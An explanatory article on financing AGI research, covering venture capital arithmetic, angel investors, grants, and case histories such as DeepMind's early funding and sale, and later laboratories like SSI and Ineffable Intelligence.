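# Paying for advanced AI research: venture capital, personal wealth, donations and investment by safety-minded funders

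## What is being asked, and the terms of investment and giving

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Research to build it costs money for years before anybody knows whether it will succeed. Venture funds, rich individuals, donors, governments and large technology companies have all paid for some of this research. They choose projects by different rules and get different things in return. Some also worry about the harm AGI could do and hope their money will make it safer.

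Researchers were arguing about who would pay for AGI long before it became an industry. In November 2007, Richard Loosemore, who had his own approach to promote, wrote on an AGI mailing list that most venture capitalists wanted proof that a technology would work before investing. He thought no AGI project could provide that proof, because nobody could build a prototype that would settle the question in advance, so investors who wanted AGI would have to accept a project with its last research step unfinished or go without. He said investors had taken such risks during the dot-com boom, when he had seen from the inside how projects started before their backers knew whether they were feasible.

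J. Andrew Rogers, another member of the list, replied that investors are there to make money and have no duty to solve AGI. He wrote that careful checking before an investment is associated with success, and that venture capitalists who skip it risk being sued by the people whose money they invest. Careless investors are also bad for the founder, because they go on to steer the company with the same poor judgement. He therefore thought AGI would do better with angel investors, who buy shares in young companies with their own money and are free to accept terrible odds. Otherwise, a researcher clever enough to build AGI could solve an easier problem in computing, sell the result and fund the research without investors.

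Loosemore and Rogers disagreed about less than their tone suggests. Both accepted that venture capitalists do not normally pay to find out whether a thing is possible. Loosemore saw this as a mistake by investors, while Rogers saw it as a rule of the trade that researchers had to live with. If both were right, venture capital would hardly fund AGI at all. They disagreed most sharply over the prototype. Rogers held that anyone who understood the problem well enough to show that no prototype could exist would understand it well enough to build the system. That seems too quick, because a person can have good grounds for doubting that a part will predict the whole without knowing how to build the whole. But Loosemore's stark choice also left out the possibility that a company might find something useful to sell while the research was still going on.

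This topic combines two questions. The first is what kind of funding suits a project that may turn out to be impossible, which matters just as much to people with no interest in safety. The second is whether people who care about safety can act on that concern by investing. An investor could buy shares in a willing company and make a profit without changing what the company builds.

The forum post *Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle* dates from the years when DeepMind, later part of Google, was a start-up that seemed to be working on social games. Its writer wanted to invest savings in "friendly" AGI, meaning AGI that would be safe for people, but could find no way to do so. The post proposed an angel group, open to the public, that would hold stakes in many relatively safe designs, with the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AGI, rating their safety.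 The writer reasoned that AGI research was going ahead regardless, so the useful thing to do was speed up the safer designs relative to the rest. When a reader asked what business model would attract investors, the answer was that the companies would sell some narrow application first. This explains where the revenue would come from, but not why investors would pay extra for safety. The scheme also needs a rating agency that can tell a safe design from a dangerous one before either exists.

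Other people feared that investment would make matters worse. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, also a forum post, starts from a real deal, in which the AI company Vicarious raised 15 million dollars from Founders Fund, a venture firm, and Good Ventures, a philanthropic organisation. The post supposes that this deal sets off 450 million dollars' worth of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that money paid for basic research on making AI more capable, it would buy about 1,500 person-years of work (at 100,000 dollars each), and nobody would have a strong incentive to make the results safe. The numbers are hypothetical, but the worry is reasonable because an early investor can draw in later ones who do not share its motives.

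The argument remains unsettled. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI, with shares that people around the world can own, stronger corporate governance, and a framework of rules set by governments. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, sees wide shareholding as one way to govern the technology.

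### Grants, loans and equity

All of these proposals depend on what the funder gets in return. A grant is money that the recipient has to spend on a stated purpose, usually with a report on the results. The donor is not repaid, gets no ownership, and has no share in the proceeds if the research makes money. The donor's main hold over the recipient is the possibility of another grant.

Some early AGI researchers asked the public for money of this kind. Goertzel's *Artificial General Intelligence Research* (2004) supported a fundraising drive for AGIRI, the non-profit side of his Novamente project and the sponsor of the list on which Loosemore and Rogers later argued. Novamente had been funding its AGI work by consulting on narrow AI, and Goertzel found the pace far too slow. Mainstream AI researchers looked to the government. AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, held its *AI Funding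 Seminar* (2007) ten days before the mailing-list exchange. The funders on the programme were DARPA (the US military's research agency), the National Science Foundation, IARPA (the intelligence agencies' research arm), and the Navy's and Army's research offices, with no venture firms or foundations.

The recipient of a loan must repay it by an agreed date, typically with interest, according to a glossary of fundraising terms by staff at the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator. The lender earns nothing extra if the company does very well. If a borrower will repay a one-year loan at 10 per cent interest either in full or not at all, the lender breaks even on average only if the chance of repayment is at least 10 in 11. Few research projects are that likely to repay, and even fewer have the income to pay interest in the meantime.

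Equity is a share in the ownership of a company. The investor has no right to get the money back on any date and loses all of it if the company fails, but owns a fixed fraction of whatever the company becomes worth. Because the possible gain is unlimited, one large success can pay for many losses, so it can be sensible to back a project that will probably fail. Venture investing relies on this. In exchange for the money, the founders give up part of the company and usually some control. Holders of ordinary shares (common stock) can normally vote for the board of directors. Venture investors mostly buy preferred stock, which can also carry the right to appoint particular directors, approve major transactions and collect money before the ordinary shareholders if somebody buys the company.

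A donor and a shareholder can therefore pay for the same experiment and want different things from it. The donor may be content for the team to publish the result and stop there, but the shareholder needs the company to become worth more to somebody else.

### Valuation, funding rounds and exit

Suppose an investor pays 2 million dollars for 20 per cent of a company. That values the whole company at 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 million. This is the post-money valuation, meaning the value after the deal, and it includes the 2 million the investor paid in. Subtracting that 2 million gives the pre-money valuation, 8 million. Confusing the two valuations changes how much of the company the investor gets. If 10 million were the pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation would be 12 million, and the same 2 million would buy only about 16.7 per cent.

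A valuation of this kind is a price that two parties agree on, and it can have little to do with what the company owns or earns. For a laboratory with no product, it is largely a guess about what later investors will pay. Very young companies often postpone the valuation by issuing a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares when the company next sells them.

Companies raise money in stages called funding rounds, in which several investors invest on the same or similar terms. A seed round usually comes first, then Series A, Series B and so on. According to SEC staff, a company raising a Series A often has its first customers and a proof of concept, a Series B commonly pays for expanding production and sales, and a Series C commonly helps the company prepare for a stock-market listing. An AGI project of the sort Loosemore described does not fit these stages, because it has no customers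 and, on his account, can have no proof of concept until the work is finished.

Each round also creates new shares, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. This dilution doesn't necessarily make them poorer, because a smaller percentage of a more valuable company can be worth more, but it matters to an investor who bought shares for their voting rights.

The investor's gain stays on paper until an exit, the sale or stock-market listing that turns shares into cash. Shares in a private company are hard to sell before then, because buyers are few and US law restricts resale. The terms of preferred stock also affect how the proceeds of a sale are divided. If the company in the example sells for only 3 million dollars, an investor with the right to recover the original 2 million before other shareholders are paid receives that full amount, despite owning only a fifth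 of the shares.

### Venture funds and angels

The managers of a venture fund, called general partners, raise money from limited partners, typically institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and use it to buy equity in young companies. Limited partners have little say in which companies the managers choose. The managers commonly earn a yearly fee and a share of the profits; SEC staff give 2 per cent and 20 per cent as an example. Funds usually last at least ten years, and by the end the managers need to exit every company they still hold.

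Rogers's advice follows from this arrangement. A fund manager who backs a hopeless project out of enthusiasm risks other people's money, such as their pensions, while an angel risks only their own. An angel can therefore decide that a small chance of AGI, or of safer AGI, is worth more to them than the likely financial return. Angels can also wait as long as they like, but one person's savings, or even their fortune, may run out before the research is done.

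Evidence from outside AI supports the same conclusion. In *Between Invention and Innovation*, a study for the US Department of Commerce, Branscomb and Auerswald (2002) examined who pays for technology between the first invention and a marketable product. According to a summary by SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, most of the money for this phase came from angel investors, corporations and the federal government, and venture capitalists were not among the main sources. SSTI took this as evidence that markets allocate risk capital to early-stage technology inefficiently. The finding is equally consistent with venture capitalists knowing what they are good at and leaving the early work to others. Either way, a researcher with an unproven machine in 2007 had better prospects with other funders than with venture capitalists.

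### Technical risk, market risk and the length of the wait

Technical risk is the chance that nobody can build the product, and market risk is the chance that nobody buys it. The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2009), in *Market Risk and Technology Risk*, defines market risk as the chance that the company runs out of funding before it finds its customers. A drug that cures a common cancer carries very high technical risk and very little market risk, while the reverse is true of a new restaurant-booking app.

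Most inventions carry both technical and market risk. In *Taking Technical Risks*, Branscomb and Auerswald describe the "valley of death" between showing that an idea works under controlled conditions and having a product ready to sell, and they stress that technical risks always come with market risks. The chances of overcoming each risk multiply, so if a machine has a 20 per cent chance of working, and a working machine has a 50 per cent chance of finding enough buyers, the investor has a 10 per cent chance of success.

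The time an investment takes to pay off matters separately from its technical and market risk. A fund that must return its investors' money in ten years cannot use a project that pays off in thirty, even if the payoff is certain. Waiting also costs patient investors money. A person who could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere needs nearly seven dollars back after twenty years for every dollar invested today, before any allowance for failure.

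AGI research had all three problems. Nobody knew which design would work, if any would, or when. There was market risk because the first builder might not be the one who profits, even though a machine that could do most intellectual work ought to find customers. The investor Rob May, in *AI Investor Reveals*, passes over companies that announce AGI as their mission because he expects the value to go to the uses of AGI and not to the platform that gets there first. Another investor's post, Founder Collective's *If AGI Is Coming, Why Invest in Anything?*, states a general rule that venture capital "doesn't fund inventions, it funds adoption". Both investors are explaining their own habits, so their accounts are weak evidence about who will profit from AGI, but somewhat better evidence about how investors would have responded to a pitch for AGI research.

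### The prediction that private investors would never pay

In 2018, six technology investors discussed funding for AGI on a panel at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports that they agreed AGI was much too far off for venture capitalists, who want their money back with a profit in five to ten years. Tak Lo, a partner at an Asian start-up accelerator, was interested in general AI intellectually but less so as an investor. Jakub Kotowski of the drug company MSD thought the wait was too uncertain even for companies the size of Google and IBM. The panel wanted governments to pay for the distant research, after which private investors could pick out whatever looked viable. No one had a concrete plan for government funding, though some suggested giving public money to private investment managers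 like themselves.

Futurism's reporter drew the strongest conclusion, that people who wanted to build AGI would never get the private funding they needed and that no start-up would ever discover it by accident.

This prediction depends on AGI being decades away, on investors believing so, and on a company earning nothing until AGI arrives. It also assumes that everyone with private money is working to a fund's deadline, which is untrue of angels and the very rich. The strict version was already doubtful when the panel met, because Vicarious had raised its 15 million dollars years earlier. Private funding was also growing fast. Nanda (2020), in *Financing "Tough Tech" Innovation*, puts worldwide venture investment at less than 40 billion dollars in 2009 and more than 250 billion in 2019. Most of that growth had nothing to do with AGI, but more money overall leaves more room for unusual investments.

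Marian Gazdik, a panellist from the start-up network Startup Grind, said that investors are "like sheep" and wait for somebody else to make the first big move. If he was right, their absence from AGI in 2018 was poor evidence that they would stay away, since a single large investment might bring in the rest.

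## How venture funds choose projects, and what their deadlines rule out

The five-to-ten-year limit that the Prague investors described comes from how a fund raises money and how many of its investments fail. Simple arithmetic shows how heavily a long wait counts against a project, and how a few AGI laboratories got venture money anyway.

### From the limited partners' money to the exit

Suppose a new ten-year fund raises 100 million dollars from its limited partners. A yearly fee of 2 per cent of the whole amount takes 20 million over the ten years and leaves 80 million to invest. Over the first few years, the managers choose twenty companies and put 4 million into each. A company they back in the fourth year has about six years to reach an exit.

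The limited partners could have bought shares on the stock market, which they can sell on any working day, so they expect the fund to do much better than the market. Say they want 300 million back, before the managers take their share of the profit. If eleven of the twenty companies fail completely and the next eight return twice what the fund put in, those eight bring in 64 million. The last company has to return 236 million, 59 times the 4 million invested in it.

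The example is a little harsh, because an investor who loses money on a company may still recover part of it, but the proportions are realistic. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) used data on American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent ended at a loss to the investors. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the investment, and those produced about half of all the money returned. The paper had to estimate many of the returns because sale prices were missing, but it found much the same pattern under a wide range of assumptions. The largest successes can return far more than five times the investment. Sequoia Capital, a venture firm, put 12.5 million dollars into Google in 1999, and by the time it sold in 2005 the stake was worth over 4 billion, or 320 times the cost.

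Records that Kerr and colleagues obtained from one successful venture firm suggest that choosing more carefully would not get rid of the losers. The partners scored each company when they first invested, and the correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. The data cover only companies the partners had decided to back, so the partners may still have been good at turning down hopeless ones, but they could not tell which of their chosen companies would be the big success.

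Every company in the fund therefore has to be capable of becoming that success. A company certain to return three times the investment is worth less to the fund than one with a one-in-twenty chance of returning a hundred times, which returns five times the investment on average. This ought to favour AGI research, where failure is likely and the possible payoff is enormous, but the payoff may come too late for the fund.

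### How the wait raises the hurdle

Let p be the chance that a project succeeds, T the number of years until it pays, and r the yearly return that the investor requires on average, with failures included. One dollar invested today must then grow, on average, to (1 + r)^T dollars. If the project fails, it pays nothing. If it succeeds, it pays M dollars for each dollar invested, so the average payoff is p × M. The investment is worth making only if

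p × M ≥ (1 + r)^T, or M ≥ (1 + r)^T / p.

In an illustrative case, a fund requires a return of 25 per cent a year and each project has a 10 per cent chance of success. Over five years, a success must pay about 31 times the stake, because 1.25^5 is about 3.05 and only one project in ten is expected to succeed. Over fifteen years, 1.25^15 is about 28.4, so the required payout rises to about 284 times the stake.

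| Chance of success | Paid after 5 years | Paid after 10 years | Paid after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 times | 9 times | 28 times |
| 10% | 31 times | 93 times | 284 times |
| 1% | 305 times | 931 times | 2,842 times |

The ten extra years multiply the hurdle by 1.25^10, or about 9.3, which has the same effect as a ninefold fall in the odds of success. A project certain to succeed in fifteen years would therefore be roughly as attractive to the fund as one with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in five.

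Much of this penalty depends on r, the annual return the investor requires. An investor who required 10 per cent a year would need about 42 times the stake after fifteen years at the same odds, instead of 284 times. A fund's ten-year limit would still apply even if its managers accepted a lower return.

Dilution further raises the sale price the company must reach. Suppose an investor pays 2 million dollars for 20 per cent of a laboratory, and later rounds cut that holding to 10 per cent. To return about 31 times the investment, the laboratory must sell for about 610 million dollars, or about 5.7 billion with the fifteen-year wait.

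The weak point of the calculation is p. Kerr and colleagues borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they are not. In 2010 one sensible person could have given an AGI laboratory a 10 per cent chance of success and another 1 per cent, and the second person's hurdle would have been ten times higher. The effect of waiting is much less open to argument because it depends only on r and T.

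### Paying for one experiment at a time

Venture investors normally release money in stages, and each stage has a milestone that should show whether the company deserves more. One round might test whether the technology works, and the next whether customers will buy it. The managers in the example would therefore be unwise to give each company its full 4 million on the first day.

Kerr and colleagues use an invented project to show the value of running an experiment before investing. The project costs 110 dollars and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 10,000. It brings in 100 dollars on average, so it isn't worth funding. Now suppose an experiment comes first. It gives a good result one time in ten, and the project then has a 10 per cent chance of success, so the overall chance is still 1 per cent. After a good result, the project is worth 1,000 dollars on average and costs 110, for a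 gain of 890. Since this happens one time in ten, the opportunity is worth 89 dollars at the start, and any experiment that costs less than that is worth running. The whole improvement comes from not spending the 110 dollars the other nine times.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, call it virtually impossible to know a new venture's potential without learning about it through a sequence of investments. Loosemore complained that no prototype could settle in advance whether an AGI design would work, but an investor who pays in stages doesn't need that settled. A partial result that raises the odds of success from 1 per cent to 10 per cent is enough to justify the next payment. If Loosemore meant that no experiment could shift the odds at all until the last piece was in place, staging would be useless and his project would have been a very bad fit for a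 venture fund.

Staging works only if investors actually stop funding projects that disappoint. They can refuse to put in more money, and their contracts often let them replace the chief executive or change the company's direction. New investors, who have no earlier decision to defend, also tend to join at each round. Kerr and colleagues think large corporations find stopping harder, partly because the managers' careers depend on the project and partly because the parent company can always find a little more money. Stopping early can hurt basic research, where ambiguous results are common and may only mean that the work needs more time.

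A company that raises money in stages also risks needing more when investors have lost interest in the whole field, even if its own research is going well. Venture capitalists call this financing risk. It affects experimental technologies most because they need many rounds of funding. A company can protect itself by raising more money in each round, but its investors then lose some of their ability to stop funding it early.

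### What a near-term payoff can be

The formula does not include revenue. T is the time until somebody pays the investor, and p is the chance that somebody does. For an investor who plans to sell to a later investor, p is the chance of a result good enough to persuade that buyer.

Suppose a laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of building AGI in fifteen years. An investor who waits for AGI needs a success to return about 2,842 times the stake. Suppose the laboratory also has a 10 per cent chance of producing an impressive demonstration within five years, after which a larger company would buy it. An investor who plans to sell at that point needs a return of only 31 times the stake, although AGI is no closer. The sale repays the investor on time because the buyer takes over the remaining ten years of waiting.

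Venture funds pay for many biotech start-ups, even though drugs take a long time and a great deal of money to develop. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to the market for partly tested drugs. A start-up might run an experiment that raises a drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent, and a pharmaceutical company will buy the drug at that stage. The buyer can check the science, patents protect it from theft, and drug companies compete for good candidates. Clean-energy start-ups lack such a market, so their investors face a greater risk of being unable to sell before the work is finished.

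An AGI laboratory can therefore do without customers if it has a convincing intermediate result and a rich buyer who can inspect it. If it has neither, the fund's deadline rules it out, which excludes research with no visible result before the end and research whose results the laboratory must give away before anyone has paid for them. Some safety-motivated work is also harder to fund this way. An experiment showing that a promising design is dangerous may be very useful to the public, but it gives the next investor little reason to pay more for the company that ran it.

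### Which technologies fit

Funds have concentrated on fields where experiments are cheap and quick. American venture firms invested about 22 billion dollars in 2010, 51 per cent of it in information technology and 27 per cent in the life sciences. Kerr and colleagues cite industry estimates that the cost of setting up a software company fell from 5 million dollars to less than 50,000 in a decade, because founders could use free software and rent computers by the hour. Investors could try far more ideas for the same money, including ideas from young and inexperienced founders they would once have turned away.

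In renewable energy, by contrast, venture capitalists invested heavily in biofuels and solar power for a short time, then mostly moved to energy-saving software and similar products. They had found that a company often had to build a large plant before it could show that its technology worked at a reasonable cost. Computing can make an expensive technology cheap to test. TerraPower, a nuclear start-up that Bill Gates backed early on, could learn about its reactor by simulating the inside on a supercomputer, where once it would have had to spend billions on a real one first.

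A project's subject is a poor guide to whether a venture fund will back it. The decision depends on how much the next informative experiment costs and how long it takes. AGI research now fits these criteria less well than it once did. Around 2010, a small laboratory needed salaries, an office and some computers, and it could test its programs in simulated worlds many times a day. Research that needs a vast computer is more like a solar plant, because both require a large investment before they can show results.

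Venture money seems to go with rapid growth in companies that fit the funds' criteria. Kerr and colleagues compared companies that got venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with similar companies that did not. By 2007, 75 per cent of the venture-backed companies and 66 per cent of the others had closed. But the surviving venture-backed companies together employed 3.64 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors together employed two-thirds as many as their whole group had. The economists acknowledge that venture capitalists may have picked companies that were going to grow anyway.

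The choice also lies with few people. The United States had 462 active venture firms in 2010, and often only a handful of investors decide whether a company continues, long before it has a product that can compete in the market. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda (2020) worry about the power of the investors who hold and direct much of the money for radical new technology. They also worry that venture firms have become less attentive in recent years to how their companies are governed. This concentration can help an unusual project, because it may need only one unconventional investor to get started.

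### DeepMind, from a family vote to Google

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, needed two unusual investors. Sebastian Mallaby tells the company's story in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future* retells the part about funding. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, wanted to build general intelligence by combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. He had no product in mind, and one prominent AI researcher told him the idea was nonsense. The founders described the company's mission differently to different listeners, according to Infobae's *Del ajedrez a la revolución de la I.A* (2026).

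David Gammon, an angel investor, was willing to invest only if his family agreed, a condition no fund manager could have explained to a pension fund. The founders went to his home and pitched to his wife, an artist, and his three sons, the youngest of them in middle school. The family voted unanimously to invest. Hassabis later told Mallaby that he could not have got the company started without Gammon, though he plainly thought pitching to the family was an absurd way for a serious scientist to spend his time.

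DeepMind's first large investment came from a venture firm. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected AI to transform the world. According to the blog Millicosm's *Book Review*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them there to Peter Thiel of Founders Fund. In December 2010 Founders Fund paid 2.3 million dollars for nearly half of DeepMind, valuing the company at about 5 million. Mallaby attributes these terms to a lack of other available capital. LessWrong's *Book review* adds that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because so few others believed in it. The low price also mattered, since a stake bought that cheaply can meet a very high return target.

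By 2013 DeepMind was teaching programs to play old Atari games such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The programs received the screen pixels and the score, but not the rules. This was a scientific test of whether a program could learn from experience in a closed world. It was also a good milestone for raising money, because it was cheap to repeat, anyone could watch the result, and the investors had played the same games as children. Success at Atari could not show that the method would work outside games, so DeepMind's investors had to take that on trust.

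DeepMind came close to missing its payroll while its research was progressing, which is a plain example of financing risk. Hassabis was counting on a Series C round of 65 million dollars, and it was nearly complete when Founders Fund withdrew a promised 10 million. He found a replacement at the last moment. Thiel had decided by late 2012 that DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The LessWrong reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre objection for that date. The objection to the price makes sense under the hurdle formula, because an investor who pays more to get in earns a smaller multiple from the same sale price.

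Hassabis was by then spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake, had boasted about DeepMind to Larry Page of Google, and Google's Alan Eustace then sent an email. Page argued that Hassabis could spend his career trying to build a company like Google or could use Google's resources to build AGI. The two companies began talks in the autumn of 2013, according to Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis*. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, and Facebook offered more than Google did. On the LessWrong reviewer's reading, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, though he also bargained over who would oversee the technology. Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014. Blockworks puts the price at $650 million, while reports at the time ranged from $400 million upwards.

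Founders Fund had held its DeepMind shares for a little over three years. At a price of 650 million for the company, its original share would have returned about 140 times its investment. Later rounds must have diluted the holding, but even a quarter of that share would have returned about 35 times. For a fund that requires 25 per cent a year, a 35-fold return after three years would justify an investment with about a one in eighteen chance of success. DeepMind had not built AGI and had no significant product. Like a biotech start-up with one good trial, it had a demonstration and several rich companies that wanted the people behind it.

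The panellists in Prague were right about the deadline, and DeepMind had met it four years before they spoke. But they missed that a fund could profit from AGI research without AGI being built. The buyer then took on costs that DeepMind's venture investors would have struggled to cover. Not long after the sale, DeepMind was spending 260 million dollars a year on staff, four times what the Series C was meant to raise.

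The LessWrong reviewer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic show that DeepMind could have stayed independent, with difficulty. That may be right, but in 2013 Hassabis couldn't point to Google's purchase of DeepMind as evidence of what a laboratory could sell for, or to ChatGPT as evidence that the public wanted the results. OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their money after both.

### Billions before a product

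Even Anthropic had trouble raising venture capital at first. More than twenty venture firms turned it down, according to Anjney Midha, one of its investors, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* reports that venture firms dismissed the company as a science project. Midha has some interest in making his own judgement look rare, but the story fits how venture funds usually choose projects, and Anthropic's first investors came from outside the usual firms.

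Since 2024 some new laboratories have had almost the opposite experience. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, which Ilya Sutskever founded that year after leaving OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. SSI aims to build a superintelligence, an AI more capable than people, and to put safety above all else. It said it would release nothing until it had done so. Investors valued it at 5 billion dollars in September 2024. In 2025 they put in about 2 billion more at a valuation of 30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Greenoaks Capital led the round, and the well-known venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had also invested heavily. SSI had about twenty employees, so the round came to roughly 100 million dollars per employee.

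That closely resembles the unfinished project that Loosemore wanted investors to accept in 2007. James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, a venture firm that had not invested, called it "super-high risk" but saw that the winners might share in changing the world.

In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI. SSI expected the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The companies did not publish the amount, but a source told The Information, an American technology publication, that it was several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Press reports on the deal gave a valuation of 32 billion dollars, but that figure seems to date from April 2025, so it is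 little help in estimating what Nvidia paid.

Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting rare access to its secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). SSI had shown the public nothing in two years, but it privately showed evidence to an investor able to judge it. Outsiders cannot tell how good that evidence was. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised 7 billion dollars in total and suggested that a first product might be close.

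Other researchers have raised money in a similar way, and the press calls their companies "neolabs". Most hope to succeed with methods they think the largest developers have neglected. David Silver, who worked on the Atari games at DeepMind, raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, at a valuation of 5.1 billion. Sequoia and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Nvidia and Google joined it, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. The company plans to reach superintelligence with programs that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds instead of from human writing. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that by September the company was giving the title of co-founder to six new recruits, one from a venture firm. In the same month Emulate, a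 start-up by former DeepMind researchers who work on world models (AI systems that simulate an environment), was in talks to raise up to 700 million dollars but had not closed the deal, according to Dina (2026) in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

DeepMind sold nearly half its equity for 2.3 million dollars, while Silver's new company raised nearly 500 times as much by selling a little over a fifth.

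### What changed in investors' calculation

The largest change is in how much investors think a success could be worth. SSI was valued at 30 billion dollars in 2025. If investors require a return of 25 per cent a year and wait five years, their stake has to be worth about three times as much on average, which means an average company value of about 92 billion. If SSI could be worth at most 200 billion, investors would need to believe it had a 46 per cent chance of getting there. If it could reach 2 trillion, a 4.6 per cent chance would be enough. For Ineffable Intelligence, valued at 5.1 billion, the chance of reaching 2 trillion would need to be only about 0.8 per cent. Dilution would raise all these figures, and doubling the wait to ten years would roughly triple them.

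The Philadelphia Inquirer gives 2 trillion dollars as a possible value for Anthropic at its planned stock-market listing, after SpaceX listed at 1.7 trillion in June 2026. Anthropic had raised more than 130 billion dollars by then and OpenAI more than 180 billion, compared with 2.4 billion for Facebook before its listing in 2012. However, Anthropic's listing is still only planned, so it does not yet count as an exit, and the price depends on the same enthusiasm that is financing the new laboratories.

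Investors can also get their money out earlier than they once could. Some early investors and employees of AI companies sell their shares privately, in what is known as the secondary market. This shortens T for anyone able to sell, but the research still takes just as long.

Investors in the new laboratories point to the founders' records rather than to products. Sonya Huang of Sequoia said that fewer than a handful of people had done truly foundational work and that Silver was one. Sutskever was the main attraction at SSI. Such records are better evidence than Hassabis could offer in 2010, but they concern earlier methods, and Silver and Sutskever are both raising money on the claim that they have found a different one. Sutskever's appeal also makes SSI a poor test of whether investors will pay for safety. Safety is in the company's name and mission, but the reasons for investing reported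 in the press are his talent and the size of the potential payoff.

Some of the new money comes from companies such as Nvidia and Google, which, unlike venture funds, have no ten-year deadline. They also sell the chips and computing that laboratories need, so an investment can bring them a large customer even if the shares do badly, and they can accept a lower return on those shares. SSI had been using Google's chips, and Google's parent company was already a shareholder when Nvidia invested. Venture firms have had to adapt to keep up. Menlo Ventures could not fund its share of Anthropic from an ordinary fund, so in 2024 it gathered many smaller investors into a separate $750 million vehicle.

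Fear of being left out has probably also played a part. Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, but at least 95 investors now hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Karan Mehandru of the venture firm Madrona told the New York Times, in an article republished by the Inquirer, that few large funds want to admit they missed both. Investors have now moved together, like the flock Marian Gazdik described in Prague. Following the others is less foolish than it sounds, because a fund that misses the one huge success in its decade cannot make up for it with sensible smaller investments.

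Kerr and colleagues write that companies receiving their first venture money in hot markets like this one tend to fail more often than others, but those that succeed fetch higher prices. When funding is plentiful, investors can try stranger projects because they expect someone else to pay for the next round. The Insider, citing the Financial Times, reported that investors were openly questioning OpenAI's valuation in April 2026. Nvidia still invested in SSI three months later. A laboratory that has raised several billion dollars at once can survive a loss of investor enthusiasm for longer than DeepMind could in 2013. But if it spends the money on computers and still has only private evidence to show, it will need someone to replace far more than $10 million.

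## Angel investors and people who fund research from their own fortunes

Someone who pays for research with their own money has no limited partners and no deadline for getting the money back. They can also choose the yearly return they require, which is r in the hurdle formula M ≥ (1 + r)^T / p. If they are content to get their money back on average, r is zero, and a project with a 10 per cent chance of success must return 10 times the stake if it succeeds, whether it takes five years or fifteen. A fund that requires 25 per cent a year would need 284 times the stake from the same project if it took fifteen years.

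Some people who fund research with their own money don't need it back. They may want to see AGI built, or built safely, or they may just find the question interesting, and nobody can object if they treat the money as spent. J. Andrew Rogers directed AGI researchers to angel investors in 2007 because of this freedom.

John Carmack, who programmed the games Doom and Quake and later worked on virtual reality at Oculus, started Keen Technologies to work on AGI. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he said the company had "zero near-term business opportunities". A former Oculus partner had invited him to make game content with AI instead. Carmack thought that company would almost certainly be worth a billion dollars, but he turned it down because he expected early commercial success to distract him from AGI. If AGI was worth trillions, he thought even a couple of per cent's chance of achieving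 it was a good bet for someone with no fear of ruin. He considered this a bad way for most people to think.

On those figures, a 2 per cent chance of 1 trillion dollars is worth 20 billion dollars on average, a thousand times the 20 million that Keen had raised. This average makes the bet look better than it is, because Keen would be unlikely to keep the whole trillion and would earn nothing in 49 cases out of 50. A fund handles such odds by investing in many companies, while a rich person can risk only a small part of their wealth.

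### Webmind and its backers

Ben Goertzel tried to build a thinking machine with private money before he started the Novamente project. His company, Webmind, closed in April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described how he and five co-founders had kept finding new people to pay for it.

The founders had little luck with venture capitalists at first. Early in 1998 the family of one co-founder, the former Wall Street analyst Lisa Pazer, put in enough money to run the company for about three months. A Wall Street Journal column about the company then brought in money from wealthy readers, which lasted roughly another six months. Then a large loan from a friend kept the company going until it received investment from a small Chicago venture firm, one of whose partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. More than once, the money reached the bank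 a couple of hours before the pay cheques had to go out.

A few of the individual investors understood the research, including two psychologists who were friends of Goertzel's. Most, according to Goertzel, saw clever people doing something exciting during the internet bubble. A partner at the Chicago firm told potential investors that they would have a good story for cocktail parties whether Webmind succeeded or turned out to be a swindle. People who invest for such reasons don't ask for a prototype, which suited Webmind well in 1998, but they also have little reason to stay when the excitement passes.

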